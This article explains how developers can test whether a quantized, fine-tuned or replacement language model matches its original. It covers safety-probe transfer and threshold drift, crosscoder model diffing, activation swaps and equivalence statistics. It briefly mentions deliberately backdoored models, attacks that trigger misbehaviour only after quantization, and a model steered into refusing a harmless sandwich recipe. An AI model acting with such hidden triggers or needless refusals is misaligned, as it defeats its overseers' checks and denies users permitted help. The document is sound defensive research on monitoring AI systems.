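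A large change in direction doesn't always break a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to each model's chat version and to a version distilled from a reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by no more than 0.03 on the main test set. If rotation were the only change, a 30° rotation would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two classes. The probes kept more separation than this on the distilled models, perhaps because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weight vector.

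### The threshold can fail while the ranking holds

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of them trigger an alarm. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, AUC stays the same, but about 15% of harmless prompts now trigger an alarm.

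Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this size in public models. They made 18 comparisons before and after an update, and AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, and the largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate fell by more than half in one comparison, the update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2. A fall is more dangerous because the probe also catches fewer harmful prompts, in this case 36.5% after the update compared with 73.8% before.

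The developer can easily correct the false-alarm rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. In all nine comparisons in the first part of the study, this brought the rate back to its target without any new labels.

### Using a linear map between unrelated models

Separately trained models have different coordinates, so a probe trained on one usually fails on another unless it is modified. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and units. The average AUC was 0.497, no better than guessing.

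The developer can instead fit a map between the two models on ordinary text and use it to transfer the probe. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) did this for 30 ordered pairs of models, fitting a rotation (by the Procrustes method) on 600 unlabelled sentences. On four tasks, including recognising unsafe requests and true statements, the simplest probes kept about 86% to 99% of their advantage over guessing.

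More flexible maps matched the second model's activations more closely, but the probes then worked less well. Activations on ordinary sentences vary mostly along a few directions, so a map that minimises average error can shrink the other directions without adding much error. With 20,000 sentences, a regression map shrank the lowest-variance quarter of directions 7.1 times as much as the highest-variance quarter. Some of the probes relied on those low-variance directions, which a rotation does not shrink. A close fit between two models' activations is therefore poor evidence that a particular probe will transfer.

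Transfer also worked less well for properties of the model's behaviour than for properties of the prompt. A probe that predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user had an AUC of 0.82 when trained and tested on the same model, but 0.62 after transfer. Part of the drop occurred because the two models changed their answers on different prompts, so the old labels were often wrong for the new model. Probes for some prompt properties are also hard to transfer. When Chen and colleagues moved probes between two very small models, the probes did reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those about code or language until the team retrained them.

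### Decodable does not mean used

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. The model uses the property if changing the part of the activations that encodes it changes the output. A layer can encode whether a request is harmful even if no later layer uses that information.

A probe can also succeed because of the prompt's wording alone. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) trained probes to tell whether a question came from a subject that mainly tests knowledge or one that mainly tests reasoning. The probes succeeded in all five models, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs up to 1) of 0.78 to 0.81. But a classifier given only the question text did almost as well. In a matched comparison, the activations added just 0.02 to 0.07, which was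 not statistically significant.

Successful transfer is weaker evidence of matching representations if the probe mostly detects alarming words. Any competent model encodes the words of its prompt, so such a probe should transfer to almost any successor. To test for this, Tsatsos compared his probes with a text-only classifier. On prompts written to defeat keyword matching, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the classifier. On a second set of prompts, the probes led by 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and 38% to 68% after transfer to the distilled models.

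Whether a model must use a property, or a probe only has to be able to decode it, depends on what the probe is for. A monitor that blocks requests only needs the property to be decodable, because the developer's own software acts on the score. But a working probe doesn't show that the new model will refuse. Shire and Kim cite a separate study of compressed models that reached this conclusion about a probe for harmful requests. Kadadekar's copies kept their refusal direction almost intact, but many stopped refusing.

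### Crosscoders

A probe can only test for a property that someone has thought of. Model diffing looks for differences between two models' features without a list of properties, and its best-known tool is the crosscoder, which describes both models' activations with one shared dictionary of features. Training one works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record a pair of activation vectors, x^A and x^B, for each token. If the models split text into different tokens, align the pieces first.
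2. Feed each pair to an encoder, which produces one long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … and sets nearly all of them to zero.
3. Give every feature i a direction dᵢ^A in model A and a direction dᵢ^B in model B, and reconstruct each model's activations as the sum of its directions multiplied by the feature strengths.
4. Adjust the encoder and the directions to minimise the reconstruction loss ‖x^A − Σ fᵢdᵢ^A‖² + ‖x^B − Σ fᵢdᵢ^B‖², averaged over all the text.

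To find out which model a feature belongs to, the developer compares the lengths of its two directions:

relative decoder norm = ‖dᵢ^A‖ / (‖dᵢ^A‖ + ‖dᵢ^B‖).

A value near 1 means the feature helps reconstruct only model A, a value near 0 means it helps reconstruct only model B, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it.

The loss favours shared features. Suppose the encoder can activate one more feature for some token. A shared feature would remove 4 units of error in each model, or 8 in total, while an exclusive feature would remove 6 units in model A and none in model B. Training will pick the shared one, although the exclusive one would remove more of model A's error.

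The relative decoder norm also compares only lengths, not directions. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a standard crosscoder on two small models with different designs. It classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They conclude that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. That may be true, but the low cosine similarity doesn't establish it, because they had trained the two models separately, and even a feature that means the same in both could point in unrelated directions.

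### Reserving features for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter the bias by dividing the dictionary before training into features for model A only, for model B only, and for both. A feature reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so training can't turn it into a shared one.

They first tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. But it also generally produced more false positives. Some of these were concepts that both models shared, and others matched no concept.

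Next, they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. The features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and narrower ones for official narratives about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's reserved features included one for American exceptionalism.

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked that these features affect behaviour by steering the models, which meant adding or subtracting a feature's direction. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote something close to propaganda when they added the party feature and gave a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. An AI judge rated the effects of this feature and Llama's American exceptionalism feature across 30 prompts. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model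 and almost none in the other.

They also tested exclusivity without the crosscoder. They trained a linear map between the models, used it to convert each feature's direction from one model to the other, steered both models, and had the AI judge rate how similar the results were. All the political features received the highest exclusivity score. This shows that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's feature, though Llama may still contain information about the party's positions.

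The researchers expected to find the political features because of earlier research. When they compared two other models, they also found a feature they had not expected, which controls refusals on copyright grounds in GPT-OSS-20B. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Most of the features the method labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so someone has to sort through them. The results also varied across three random seeds. The broad party feature appeared every time, but American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese narratives appeared in only two runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to find candidates, which the developer should then check by other means.

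### Small changes from fine-tuning

Reserved features work less well when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because a narrow change in behaviour may barely alter the activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by training the crosscoder to reconstruct the difference between the two models as well. If a and b are the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model, they add the loss

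‖(b − a) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ^B − dᵢ^A)‖²,

where the sum includes only features that are not designated as shared. They also have both models write replies to ordinary prompts, then run both sets of replies through both models. This supplies more text on which the fine-tuned model differs.

The researchers tested the method on ten models that others had deliberately altered, for example by teaching them a false fact, a secret word or a habit of giving dangerous advice. In all ten, it found a feature that the researchers could link to the altered behaviour, while three older versions of the crosscoder each succeeded on four to six. The weakest success was with a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. Steering that model with the feature had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about preferences.

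A method designed to find small differences between models might also report differences that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues therefore compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and every feature not designated as shared had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have no difference to reconstruct. A developer would learn more by comparing the original with a copy that has small, harmless differences, such as one rounded to 8 bits.

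Anthropic has used model diffing in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the company used it in the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour linked to awareness of being tested emerged during training. This compared stages in one model's training, but a developer choosing a replacement may have to compare models with different designs.

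### Swapping part of one model's activations into another

Steering shows that a direction affects one model's behaviour. A causal interchange tests whether two models use the same information in a compatible way. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, does this mainly with small networks that count objects. Each network reads a series of symbols and must then write the same number of responses. The test goes as follows:

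1. For each model, learn a rotation that gathers the information it uses into the first k coordinates and leaves everything else in the remaining ones.
2. Show model A five objects and model B three.
3. Replace the first k coordinates in model B with those from model A, and keep the rest of model B's activations.
4. Undo the rotation and let model B continue.
5. Check whether model B now writes five responses instead of three.

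If h_A and h_B are the two models' activations, Q_A and Q_B their rotations (with a scaling factor), and D a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activations are

h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A].

The same procedure also runs from B to A and between two inputs to the same model. Grant reports the accuracy in the worst direction, so a match in only one direction does not count as a pass.

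This is stronger evidence than a correlation. Two models' activations may both correlate with the count only because both models received the same input. In the swap, model B's input contains three objects, and only the replaced coordinates encode the number five. If model B then writes five responses, those coordinates encode the count in both models, and model B uses them.

The two kinds of evidence can disagree. Grant compared a recurrent network, which updates a running memory, with a transformer. Their hidden states were fairly similar by CKA, but swaps between them mostly failed. The recurrent network stores the count, whereas earlier research showed that the transformer recalculates it at every step. A swap is also more restrictive than stitching, which replaces all the receiver's activations and can use information that the sender ignores.

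Grant also tried the method on a language model with 1.5 billion weights, which he had fine-tuned into toxic and nontoxic versions. Swaps between toxic versions worked better than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic version, but swaps between nontoxic versions were not significantly better than these mixed swaps. That is a problem for a developer comparing a safe model with its replacement, because the original is nontoxic.

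To test refusals, a developer could run a harmful request through the original and a harmless one through the copy, then replace the copy's value along the refusal direction with the original's. If the copy then refuses, its later layers still respond to the refusal signal. Putting the copy's value into the original tests whether the copy's early layers still produce a strong enough signal. Together, the swaps could show which layers are at fault when a copy has kept its refusal direction but stopped refusing.

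The developer must be able to change activations inside both models and must know in advance what a successful swap should do, which is obvious for counting but much less so for deception. Each test also covers only one kind of information at the chosen layer. The learned rotation carries some of the same risk as a trained connector, because it may include activity that the models don't normally use. Grant tries to limit this by keeping k small, but can't guarantee that it never happens.

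### Objections to comparing features

A dictionary never captures everything in a layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders accounted for about 82% of the variance in the activations, and a small but important direction could lie in the rest. For example, they used another method to get Llama's directions for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour, then compared these with the 131,072 features. The highest cosine similarity was only 0.38.

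A combination of features can still replace a missing one. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated Llama's sycophancy direction into a weighted average of Qwen's matching shared features, and adding that average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. But they knew which direction to look for, and someone browsing the dictionary for unknown differences would not have found sycophancy as a separate feature.

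Rare features are even harder to learn. A feature active on one token in a million appears only about 100 times in 100 million tokens, so learning it hardly lowers the average loss. Letting the models write part of the training text, as Kassem and colleagues do, helps if the new behaviour shows up in replies to ordinary prompts, but not if it depends on a trigger phrase that appears nowhere in the text.

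The most serious objection is that behaviour can change while the features stay the same. Tsatsos cites a study of chat models in which the original model's features remained relevant but became active in different patterns. Similarly, Kassem and colleagues found that steering along the direction for dangerous advice made the original model misbehave too, so fine-tuning had activated a tendency that was already there. Two models can therefore share a feature with a relative decoder norm of 0.5 and still behave differently.

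Defenders of model diffing can reply that it covers more than the features found in only one model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines it to include differences in how two models use the features and circuits they share. But a standard crosscoder averages the two models' signals into one strength per feature, which hides some of those differences. The developer can compare the signals before they are averaged to see whether a shared feature responds to different prompts in each model. Steering both models along that feature by the same amount then tests whether their later layers react to it the same way.

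## Putting the tests together into one equivalence claim

Developers who publish a compressed model rarely report even the least demanding of these tests. In August 2026, Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, taken from research papers, software vendors' documents and model cards (the descriptions that accompany released models). He preregistered the audit, fixing its rules before calculating any results. None of the sources had declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards.

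None of them comes with item-level results for the tasks in its claim either, so no outsider can calculate churn or run an equivalence test. Three model cards come with such results, but for other tasks. Storage is a poor reason to leave them out, since the results for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes.

Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. He could assess 11 of them numerically, using a 2-point margin and churn estimated from public records, and ten of those evaluations had enough questions to support the claim. (Where a claim covered several benchmarks, he pooled their questions, so there may not have been enough for each benchmark separately.) The eleventh, in the paper that introduced GPTQ, used 1,838 questions, and his formula required 2,010. He notes that it would pass if churn were slightly lower than his estimate. But his sample sizes need a 39% correction,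 and with it the GPTQ evaluation has too few questions across the whole middle half of the churn values he considered.

For ten days, Singh's published audit mistakenly used the largest difference each source had measured as that source's margin, and it counted four evaluations as too small. Measured differences are usually much smaller than any tolerance the source would have chosen, so these margins were far too strict, and Singh withdrew the figure.

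His proposed reporting standard has five lines:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn next to the accuracy gap.
4. Compare the number of questions used with the number required.
5. Release the item-level results.

This is a good minimum for any two similar models, whether or not one is compressed. But it doesn't cover refusals, behaviours too rare for a benchmark, or monitors that read activations. It also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. For answers scored on a scale, such as summaries, Singh suggests, but hasn't tested, replacing churn in the sample-size formula with the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on the same item.

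### A fuller procedure

The procedure below extends Singh's standard to refusals, rare behaviours and monitors. The parts marked "proposal" and the overall sequence don't come from a published source.

| Step | What the developer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down the two systems and the intended use | Proposal |
| 2 | Picks the level of match that the use needs | Proposal |
| 3 | Declares a margin for each behaviour | Singh and Lakens for accuracy; proposal for the rest |
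| 4 | Measures the noise floor by rerunning both models | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
| 5 | Fixes the sample sizes | Lakens and Singh for each test; standard statistics for the combination |
| 6 | Runs the tests from cheap to costly and stops at a failure that can't be repaired | Proposal |
| 7 | States the verdict and its scope, and releases the item-level results | Singh for the release; proposal for the rest |

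In step 1, a system includes more than its weights, because the number format, the software, the instructions the model receives and the rule for scoring its answers can all change the results. When Singh changed how he ran the test on one small model, this changed 0.8 to 1.6 times as many results as quantizing the model did. He also found public records in which the original and compressed models had answered entirely different questions. The developer should therefore check that both models receive identical prompts. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also compares single versions of a model and treats versions with different tools or safety mitigations as different.

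Step 3 takes the most judgement. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 500 questions and 12% churn, that margin would be about 4.5 points. This is reasonable for exploratory research but a bad rule for safety, because a company with a smaller test budget could then accept a larger loss of refusals. Starting from the consequences is better. If an assistant refuses 1,800 harmful requests a day and its replacement would answer 3% of them, the replacement would give 54 harmful answers a day. The company can then ask whether its other safeguards would catch them.

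For refusals, the margin should apply to the share of the original's refused requests that the copy answers, because the overall refusal rate can stay the same even when the two models refuse different requests. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% of 520 harmful requests both before and after 4-bit compression of its stored intermediate results, but the compressed version answered 10.6% of the requests that the original had refused.

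The order in step 6 follows from what each test requires. A benchmark question needs a short answer and automatic scoring. A probe needs only the activations for a prompt. A refusal test needs a full response and a person or another model to judge it. A test for rare behaviour needs tens of thousands of such responses. Stitching and feature comparisons come last, and only if the use depends on the model's internals or the developer needs to find the cause of a failure.

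A copy passes a test if the whole confidence interval is within the margin, and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the test is undecided and the developer needs more data. As Lakens points out, a statistically significant difference can still lie within the margin, and then the copy passes.

### Combining the results

The overall claim is that the copy stays within every margin, so it must pass every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) credits to a 1982 paper by Berger. Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter, because each extra test adds a chance of a false positive, but that isn't necessary here because the copy must pass them all. If the overall claim is false, the copy exceeds the margin on at least one behaviour, and it would pass the test for that behaviour at most 5% of the time.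 Adding tests can only make a false acceptance less likely. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) adds that the combined error rate is usually below 5%, so the procedure is conservative.

Drug regulators use the same rule. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a migraine drug that counts as effective only if it relieves both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Each of the two tests keeps its usual error rate.

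The drawback is lower power, because a truly equivalent copy has to pass every test. If two independent tests each have 80% power, such a copy passes both 64% of the time. With five such tests, it passes them all only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. For 80% power overall, each of the five needs 0.8^(1/5), or about 96%. At 96% each, overall power is at least 80% even if the tests aren't independent, because the chance of failing at least one is at most 5 × 4% = 20%.

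Raising each test's power from 80% to 96% takes fewer extra questions than it may seem, about 60% more for a two-sided equivalence test and about 87% more for a one-sided test. The developer can also divide the 20% chance of wrongly failing a good copy unevenly among the tests. If four cheap tests each have a 1% chance, the expensive fifth test can have a 16% chance.

The FDA rejects raising the 5% error rate to 6% or 7% to recover lost power in drug trials. Its reason applies here too, because the developer chose each behaviour on the list as essential.

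A correction is necessary when there are several ways to pass. Suppose a developer makes ten copies, each just bad enough that it should fail, and plans to use any copy that passes. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Repairing a failed copy and testing it again also adds a chance to pass. A developer who wants to allow two attempts can test each at the 2.5% level, with new prompts for the second.

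### A worked example

The company and all the results in this example are invented. The company wants to replace a 16-bit customer assistant with a 4-bit copy. Members of the public use the assistant, and a probe monitors its activations for harmful requests. The copy must therefore be about as accurate as the original, handle harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, and work with the probe. It doesn't have to give the same answer to every question, so the company will report churn but not limit it.

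The company plans five tests with 96% power each. A trial run suggests churn will be 12%. With that churn and a 2-point accuracy margin, a test needs about 2,570 questions for 80% power and about 4,100 for 96%. The company also decides in advance that it may retrain the probe once, so it tests the old and new probes at a 2.5% significance level each.

Restarting the original changes 10 of the 4,100 benchmark results and 5 of the 1,080 refusals. The copy differs from the original in far more cases, so rerun noise can't explain the differences.

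| Test | Limit declared in advance | Sample | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Within 2 points either way | 4,100 questions | −0.6 points (interval −1.5 to +0.3) | Continue |
| Monitor, old probe | Catches at most 5 points fewer harmful requests | 600 requests | −18 points | Retrain the probe |
| Monitor, new probe | Same | 600 new requests | −1 point (at worst −3.3) | Continue |
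| Harmless requests answered | Falls by at most 3 points | 1,200 requests | +1 point (at worst +0.2) | Continue |
| Refused requests that the copy answers | At most 3% | 1,080 requests that the original refused | 8.3% (interval 7% to 10%) | Reject the copy |
| Severe misbehaviour | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 responses | Not run | – |

**Accuracy.** The copy got 258 questions wrong that the original got right, and 234 right that the original got wrong. Churn is 12%, as the trial run suggested, and the gap is 0.6 points. The standard error is 0.54 points, so the whole 90% interval falls within the 2-point margin.

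For the monitor, the company sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless requests trigger an alarm in each model. The old probe catches 80% of harmful requests on the original but only 62% on the copy. A new probe, trained on the copy's activations, catches 79%, so the company can continue if it installs the new probe with the copy.

Duan's tests showed that this kind of failure is unusual after quantization alone, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also found much less damage from quantization than from fine-tuning on refusals. Damaged probes may not need retraining. In one set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no labels.

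**Refusals.** The copy answers 90 of the 1,080 harmful requests that the original refused. The whole interval lies above the 3% limit, so more data wouldn't help. A working monitor makes up for this result only if the company uses it to block requests, and then the company should test the model and monitor together. The company also couldn't have predicted the result from the copy's internals. Kadadekar tried four standard internal measures on his compressed models, and none separated the dangerous copies from the others.

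The company therefore keeps the original in service and skips the test for severe misbehaviour, which would have been the most expensive. It could next try a different 4-bit format. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that none of Kadadekar's copies in one such format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points. Even if the new copy keeps its refusals, it has to go through the other tests, because changing the format can also affect accuracy and the probe.

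The company can still make a narrower claim about the rejected copy. With these settings, it scores within 2 points of the original on this benchmark, but it refuses fewer harmful requests, and nobody has tested it for severe misbehaviour. That claim might be enough to justify using the copy to sort the company's own documents, since no outsider writes the prompts for that task.

### Objections to strict testing

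One objection is that all this costs too much. The FDA has a similar concern, and advises drug companies to think carefully before requiring success on more than two outcomes. That advice partly applies here, because each test of a behaviour that the use doesn't depend on makes the developer more likely to reject a good copy, with no benefit in return. But another thousand prompts cost far less than another thousand patients, so an AI developer can usually afford enough prompts to make up the lost statistical power. Where the use allows it, a wider margin also reduces the number of questions needed. In the example, a 3-point margin for accuracy would have reduced it from 4,100 to about 1,800.

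Another objection is that some differences are improvements. For example, *Silent Alarm* describes earlier evidence that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness. A two-sided test would reject a copy that improved too much. Lakens suggests either a margin that is wider in one direction or a one-sided test that only rules out a large loss. The developer should then claim that the copy is "no worse" instead of "equivalent". The example uses one-sided limits for everything except accuracy, where a large gain would be a reason to check what else had changed.

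No finite set of tests can rule out a deliberately hidden difference. For example, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites attacks that make a model misbehave only after quantization.

### When to evaluate the new model afresh

Proving equivalence is useful only if the original is good enough to serve as a standard, because a copy that matches an unsafe model is also unsafe. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* therefore sets conditions for a "safe reference model". The provider must know enough about the model's design and behaviour and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The model must also either have undergone a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The second route is weak because a model that qualifies this way may never have had a full assessment.

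A fresh evaluation is also better if the new model is meant to be different. A retrained model with new abilities would fail many equivalence tests because of intended changes. And comparing it with the original can't show whether the new abilities are safe, since the original has no results for them.

For rare behaviours, a fresh evaluation can also require fewer responses. Suppose both models misbehave once in 10,000 responses. Showing that their rates differ by less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 342,000 responses in total. Showing that the new model's rate is below 2 in 10,000 takes about 100,000 responses, all from the new model. The second result is also more important, because users are affected by how often the new model misbehaves, whatever the old one did.

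The same can be true of probes. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a study of probes that detect attempts to extract private information, found that they worked well on Qwen2.5-32B at 4, 8 and 16 bits, but that most became less accurate after fine-tuning. It recommends retraining them then, because retraining takes few resources. A developer who has the labelled prompts can retrain the probe instead of trying to prove that the old one still works.

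Equivalence testing is most useful when the original's evaluation was expensive and the change to the model was small and known. If experts spent months looking for dangerous abilities in the original, a good comparison can spare them from repeating all that work for a quantized copy. The EU code (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) requires a full risk assessment before a provider puts one of the most advanced models on the market, but it lets the provider reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. For a 4-bit copy, a developer might reuse the experts' findings about dangerous abilities and run new tests of refusals, which compression often changes.

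Reusing old results becomes riskier with each update. If five successive updates each lower accuracy by 1.5 points, each can pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin against the previous version, but the fifth version is 7.5 points worse than the original. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that was fully evaluated, and run a new full evaluation when the new version no longer falls within the margin.
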